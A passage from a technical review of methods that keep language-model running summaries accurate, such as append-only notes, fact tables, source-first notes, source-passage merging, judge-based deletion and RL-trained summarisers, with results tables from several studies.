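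The most direct way to prevent losses from rewriting is to leave earlier notes unchanged. The model reads the next chunk together with its notes so far and writes one new note, which a program adds to the end. In the constructed pump example, four such notes can hold all twelve facts in 36 words, within the 40-word budget.

| Chunk | Note | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HX-4520B: 38.5 l/min, test began 3 March. | 7 |
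| 2 | Comparison pump HX-4250B: 41.2 l/min, leaked after 212 hours. | 9 |
| 3 | HX-4520B: 1,400 hours without leak, 47 °C, filter replaced twice. | 10 |
| 4 | Recommends HX-4520B, €3,150 each, if filter changed every 500 hours. | 10 |

The notes fit because the report is short. If n chunks share a budget of B tokens equally, each note gets B/n tokens. A 500-token summary of a 25-chunk paper allows 20 tokens per chunk, and a 900-token summary of a 93-chunk book allows fewer than 10. The model can't shorten old notes to make room for new ones, so it must either keep every note very short from the start or exceed the budget.

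Yan and colleagues built a system that accumulates notes as it answers a question in up to four rounds of searching. In each round, the model receives the question, its earlier notes and the newly found passages, then writes its reasoning and a new note in a single call. By the fourth round, its input was 65 percent shorter on average than with the full history. Across twelve combinations of model, dataset and search method, accuracy rose in five, fell in six and stayed the same in one. Two weaker models using a simple search method gained the most, 8 to 19 percentage points. With GPT-5, the changes ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Each combination ran only once, so the small differences are weak evidence.

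The saving is relative to a full history, but a running summary is already short. Suppose a model writes a 50-token note on each chunk of a 93-chunk book. The notes total 4,650 tokens, and the model rereads about 214,000 tokens of them over the 92 updates. With a 900-token running summary, it would reread at most 83,000.

Appending also protects only what the model wrote down. Yan and colleagues found that the model was especially prone to losing numbers, timestamps and lists when it condensed a round into a note. A wrong note stays permanently, as with the two film directors. Yan and colleagues suggest holding back notes that express uncertainty, or keeping the latest original passages so that the model can still correct itself, but they tested neither idea.

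*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that is closer to ordinary summarising, though it works on customer-support conversations. A fine-tuned Mixtral model read the conversation after every new message and added a note only if there was something new. A small classifier then discarded trivial notes, such as acknowledgements. Support workers could edit the notes, and their corrections survived because the model never rewrote existing notes.

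GPT-4o judged the results on 1,200 conversations. Completeness and truthfulness are average scores on yes-or-no questions about things like the customer's problem and the promises made. Conciseness is the percentage by which the notes are shorter than the conversation.

| Method, same model | Completeness | Truthfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added notes, no filter | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.740 |
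| Added notes, filtered | 0.868 | 0.996 | 0.800 |
| Chunks of 200 words | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.690 |
| Chunks of 500 words | 0.871 | 0.976 | 0.783 |
| One summary at the end | 0.842 | 0.996 | 0.818 |

The chunk-based summaries failed the truthfulness questions roughly ten times as often as the notes did. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appending, because the note-taking model had access to the whole conversation at every step, which a model updating a running summary does not. The judge may also be lenient, since human annotators in a separate comparison scored the truthfulness of model-written English summaries at only 0.917.

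The filter shortened the notes by about a quarter but lost some of the completeness that appending had gained. In production, the system cut the time workers spent on a case by 3 percent compared with a summary written at the end, and by up to 9 percent on the most complex cases. However, it requires a model call for every new message.

### Exact values outside the prose

Another approach has a program keep exact values in a table while the model writes only the prose that explains them. For the pump report, one row might read "HX-4520B, filter change interval, 500 hours". An update can add a row or replace a value. The program leaves every other row unchanged, so a compress call cannot turn 212 hours into "about 200".

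Zahn and Chana built their fact store on this principle. When a user asks a question, a small model extracts its subject and relation. A program turns the pair into a key and looks up the stored value, and a larger model writes the answer. Each question takes about 300 tokens, however many facts the store holds. With 7,000 facts, Zahn and Chana put the cost at $0.002 per question, compared with $0.57 for putting all the facts in the prompt.

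The store answered every question correctly in the drug-measurement tests. An ordinary search system, which finds passages with similar meaning, did too with up to 10,000 facts. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the facts in their original form rather than from the keys. The keys helped when passages were nearly identical. On 40 documents in groups that differed only in details such as a value or a year, similarity search ranked the right document first 20 percent of the time, and adding key matching raised this to 100 percent.

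Keys have to be specific enough to distinguish separate results. In one of Zahn and Chana's examples, three trials of the same drug against the same target report 10, 20 and 50 nM. A key made only from the drug and the target would be the same for all three, so a later value could overwrite an earlier one. The key also has to include the trial.

Getting facts from prose into the table is harder. The drug facts were generated as separate records, so that test provides little evidence about extraction. Zhu and colleagues found that systems that extract facts lose most of them at this stage, and mem0 added numbers that the conversation never contained. A better model may not solve this, since mem0 invented more when Kwon replaced its small model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program can reject any value that does not occur in the chunk, but it would still accept a number from the chunk that was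 attached to the wrong pump.

A table also suits some facts better than others. A price fits easily, but the condition on the pump recommendation fits only if the table has a column for conditions. Readers of a printed summary can't query a database, so the important rows have to go into the summary itself and take up some of its limited space.

### Keeping the inputs of a calculation

If a summary keeps a total but not the figures behind it, nobody can correct the total later. Kwon's remedy, source-first notes, has the model keep the inputs and drop the result. In the shopping example, the note lists the quantities and prices but not the wrong total, so the model can recalculate when the user points out the error.

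Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right total from template-built notes in 99 percent of trials, and Grok 4.3 did so in all of them. Neither model ever recovered it from notes that kept only the wrong conclusion, even when neutral text made those notes at least as long as the source-first notes, so the difference came from the notes' content rather than their length.

Whoever writes a template must already know which figures matter. Kwon also wrote a source-first prompt, which instructs a model to find and keep those figures. When Llama wrote the notes, recovery fell to between 49 and 88 percent, depending on the task and on which model read them. On arithmetic, this was still 18 to 32 percentage points better than LangChain's running summary. On logic puzzles, the two were about equal, because an ordinary summary tended to keep the clues anyway. The advantage also shrank with a stronger writer.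 When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and read the notes on the arithmetic problems, the source-first prompt reached 100 percent and the running summary 91 percent.

The source-first prompt worked better in the sessions of about 25 turns where a rule determined an amount of money. As the budget shrank, recovery stayed between 56 and 82 percent with this prompt, but fell from 46 percent to zero with ordinary summaries.

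Source-first notes fail abruptly when the inputs no longer fit. Kwon lengthened the shopping list from 2 to 32 items while keeping the note's character limit fixed. Models recovered the right total in 88 percent of trials when every item fit in the note, and in none when any item was missing. A 300-character limit left room for about 5 items, and a 600-character limit for about 14.

This failure is also hard to notice. When given an incomplete list, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items and presented the result as the total, without warning, in all 96 trials. A reader might recognise an old wrong total from earlier in the document, but a newly calculated one looks like a correction.

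Kwon tested two safeguards. The first adds a line to the note stating how many of the original items it preserves. With that line, Opus pointed out that items were missing or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only 6. The second doesn't depend on the model that reads the note. Before storing a note, a program calculates the answer from the note and again from the full list, and flags the note if the answers differ. It flagged all 456 incomplete notes. This works only when the calculation is specified and the full list is still available, as it is during an update step, when the program has the new chunk. In a long document, some items may be in earlier chunks, so the program would need to keep those too.

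Irrelevant figures cause a similar loss. Kwon mixed four purchases with decoys, items that the shopper had considered but not bought. A note that kept items in order until it was full could no longer support the right total by the time there were eight decoys. Counting items doesn't help, because the note is full and looks complete. When a model wrote the notes from the prompt, it kept an average of 3.8 of the 4 purchases, and recovery stayed between 62 and 88 percent.

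Source-first notes reach the same limit sooner when they are updated repeatedly. In the chains of purchases with a 200-character note, they allowed a correct final total in nearly all chains of one or two steps, about 70 percent of chains of four steps, and no chains of eight steps.

Readers of a budget report summary usually want the total as well as its parts. Kwon recommends keeping both if they fit. A stale total lowered Llama's recovery from 100 to 95 percent and did not affect the Claude models.

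### Bringing passages back from the source

A merge of two summaries has the same weakness as a compress call, because the model can't check anything against the original text. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, supply passages from the document at every level of hierarchical merging. They tested three ways of choosing the passages:

- *Extract*: a summariser trained to select sentences picks the most important ones from each chunk.
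- *Retrieve*: a keyword search uses the chunk's summary as a query and returns the best-matching passages.
- *Cite*: the model cites numbered passages as it writes, and a program keeps those it cites most often.

The passages can then accompany the summaries as evidence (*Support*) or replace them (*Replace*), which gives six variants. The inputs were 151 sets of US court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 novels and other literary works published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens, all split into 8,000-token chunks.

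The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports the summary. PRISMA compares a summary's atomic claims with those in an expert's summary and combines recall and precision. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Legal: AlignScore | Legal: PRISMA | Books: AlignScore | Books: PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, input cut to fit | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
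| Ordinary merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary merging with citations | 82.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Extract, Support | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve, Support | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cite, Support | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| Extract, Replace | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve, Replace | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Cite, Replace | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |

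The two measures rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Replacing summaries with passages gave the highest agreement with the source, but on books it cut the overlap with the experts' summaries by almost half. Ou and Lapata found that the summaries produced this way focused on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. A passage takes more words than a summary to convey an event, so fewer events fit into the next merge. Giving the merges four times as much room helped the smaller Llama model only a little.

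Adding passages as evidence avoided this problem. The best Support variants beat ordinary merging by a modest 1.6 points on legal documents and 3.4 points on books. The citation variant did worse than ordinary merging on PRISMA, probably because the model had trouble citing accurately.

Ou and Lapata also checked individual claims, but only for one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*. The book fully supported 72.7 percent of the claims from Extract with Support, 59.1 percent from ordinary merging and 48.8 percent from Extract with Replace. The first two percentages could come from as few as 22 claims each, which would make the difference only three claims. Extract with Replace had the lowest percentage, even though its AlignScore on books was slightly higher than that of ordinary merging. Copying the source's wording may therefore have raised its score without making its claims more accurate.

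The main drawback is that every merge has a longer input. Also, the passages at each level come only from those chosen at the level below, so if the first selection misses the sentence with the filter condition, no later merge can bring it back. A running summary could use the same idea by searching all earlier chunks at each update. In the pump example, a search for "1,400 hours" at update 4 would return the sentence that names the HX-4520B. Ou and Lapata did not test running summaries, which would need a search at every update instead of in a few rounds of merging.

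### Checking each entry and deleting it

Min and Chen's method, Source-Judged Compaction, filters summaries of an agent's history without changing the summariser. The judge Jev checks every new summary, and a program then deletes the entries that Jev marks as unsupported and leaves the rest unchanged.

The shortened summary then goes to the agent and into the next compaction. Min and Chen measured reliability as the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs.

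| Agent and test | Ordinary summaries | With deletion, Jev as judge | With deletion, summariser as judge | No compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, simulated apps | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M3, simulated apps | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, office work | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| MiniMax-M3, office work | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% | 72.6% |

With Jev, reliability rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The tests had 168 and 95 tasks, so the gains ranged from two tasks to fifteen. The average success rate changed less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and falling by 1.0 in the fourth. When the summarising model judged its own entries, reliability fell below that of ordinary summaries in three of the four settings, which suggests that a poor judge can be worse than no judge.

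Deletion removed 13 to 21 percent of the entries and shortened the summaries by 14 to 27 percent. It kept at least 92.8 percent of exact identifiers but at most 12.8 percent of pending user requests. The agents used no more tokens than before, and the judge added very little to the cost.

The method checks where an entry came from, not whether it is correct, so it keeps false conclusions drawn from real observations and removes useful entries that have no source. In one task, for example, Jev deleted an unsourced note that a message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the user's original instruction, but MiniMax-M3 missed it and failed in two of three runs. A reader who has only a document's summary could not recover a deleted detail this way.

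Short entries under headings are also easier to delete than parts of ordinary sentences. In the pump summary, the safety claim shares a sentence with the 1,400 hours and the leak. Jev checks whether an entry contains information from a source, so the whole sentence would probably pass. Deleting it would remove several true claims along with the false one. A checker for prose would have to judge atomic claims and then have a model rewrite the sentence without the false one, and the model could again lose or change something in the rewrite.

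This check counts the previous summary as a source, so like any step check, it can accept an invention carried over from an earlier summary.

### Training the summariser

The methods so far work around a model's habits. Jeong and colleagues' method, MaxIM, instead trains the model to write better updates. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here an attempt is a complete pass through a document, and the natural score is how well another model answers questions from the final summary. A single score after 25 updates doesn't show which update lost the answer, so MaxIM adds two rewards at every update.

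Both rewards come from a critic, a separate model that estimates how probable a text is. Let y₁ to y_M be the tokens of the correct answers Y, and q the probability that the critic gives to each token. The first reward measures how much the summary helps to predict the answers:

r_pred = (1/M) Σᵢ [log q(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, Sₜ) − log q(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

Suppose the answer is one token, the price of the recommended pump, and the critic gives it a probability of 0.001 without a summary and 0.5 with one. The reward is log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. If the reward didn't subtract the log probability without the summary, a useless summary would score well whenever the answer was easy to guess.

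The second reward, r_cons, is the grounding score described earlier as an automatic step check. It has the same form as r_pred, but it measures how much the previous summary and the new chunk help predict the new summary. Jeong and colleagues chose this direction, rather than predicting the inputs from the summary, so that an invented sentence lowers the score.

That penalty depends on averaging over the summary's tokens. With exact probabilities, Bayes' rule makes the total log ratio the same in both directions. An unrelated sentence adds zero to that total but makes the summary longer, which lowers the average. If 30 supported tokens score 2.0 each and the model adds 4 invented tokens that score zero, the average falls from 2.0 to about 1.8.

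During training, MaxIM puts the two rewards on a common scale, gives more weight to the first, and adds them to the score for the final answers. About halfway through, it phases them out so that the model finishes training on the answer score alone. The critic has to learn from documents with known answers, but the summariser runs without the critic after training.

The table compares versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the scientific papers, with 500-token summaries. MemAgent is an earlier method that also trains a model to rewrite its notes, using only the final result as a reward.

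| Method | Score on questions | Score on early details | Supported claims per summary | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 31.3% | 17.4% | 33.0 | 98.0% |
| MemAgent | 52.9% | Not tested | 47.6 | 98.4% |
| Final answers only | 54.4% | 32.2% | 47.3 | 98.4% |
| Final answers and r_pred | 51.5% | Not tested | 49.9 | 98.4% |
| r_pred and r_cons only | 50.3% | Not tested | 63.4 | 98.1% |
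| MaxIM, all three | 66.4% | 48.6% | 54.0 | 97.5% |

Training on the final answers accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over prompting, and the added rewards account for the rest. The gain on early details is more convincing because the questions that test them differ from the ones used in training. With a limit of 100 tokens, MaxIM scored 34.3 percent, slightly higher than prompting scored with a limit of 500.

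On papers, the grounding reward didn't raise the share of supported claims, which was already near its maximum and ended slightly lower than with prompting. MaxIM's summaries also contained more claims, so they averaged about 1.4 unsupported claims, compared with about 0.7 for prompting. Yet adding the reward raised the question score by almost 15 points. Perhaps it discouraged the model from dropping content from the previous summary, since GPT-4.1 also rated MaxIM highest for carrying old content forward. On conversations, where prompting produced many more errors, the reward did reduce contradictions.

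The result is sensitive to the training schedule. When the two added rewards stayed on throughout training, MaxIM scored 57.1 percent, only 2.7 points above training on final answers alone. Phasing them out earlier or later than the chosen schedule gave about 61 percent. Anyone training a summariser on other documents may have to search for an equally effective schedule.

Judges did not always prefer MaxIM. GPT-4.1 compared summaries of papers after 20 chunks and rated MemAgent's more useful than prompted ones in 80.1 percent of pairs, and MaxIM's in 72.9 percent. When it compared the two directly, however, it preferred MaxIM's in 55 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the chunk. On conversations, summaries from a model trained only on the final result beat prompted ones for usefulness more often than MaxIM's did (79.8 against 73.8 percent), but less often for truthfulness.

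Training is the most demanding of these methods. Jeong and colleagues used 1,281 papers to prepare the critic and 533 for reinforcement learning, each with generated questions. They also needed access to train the model, so a developer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use this method.

### Which error each method reduces

| Method | Effect on omission | Effect on unsupported statements |
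|---|---|---|
| Notes never rewritten | Protects whatever the model writes down | Makes early inventions permanent |
| Values in a separate table | Protects the values that reach the table | Can store values invented during extraction |
| Source-first notes | Keep inputs but may drop results | Prevent repetition of a stale result; an incomplete list leads to a new false one |
| Source passages as evidence | Small improvement | Fewer false claims in a check of one book |
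| Source passages instead of summaries | Loses main events | Higher agreement scores, but more false claims in the same check |
| Deleting unsupported entries | Can remove useful entries | Removes many inventions |
| MaxIM | Large improvement | Improvement on conversations, none on papers |

Deletion most clearly trades less invention for more loss, because it can only remove text. Its value depends on whether a false statement would do more harm than a missing one. For a pump buyer, the invented safety claim is probably worse than losing the number of filter replacements, but deleting the 500-hour condition would be as bad as inventing a standard.

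Notes that a model never rewrites have the opposite trade-off, but checking them against the source could remove much of their disadvantage. Each note normally rests on a single chunk and never changes, so a judge needs to compare it with that chunk only once. This would take far less computation than checking a running summary against the source after every update, although notes that draw on earlier chunks would need to be compared with those chunks too. None of these studies tested this combination or compared the different methods on the same documents.
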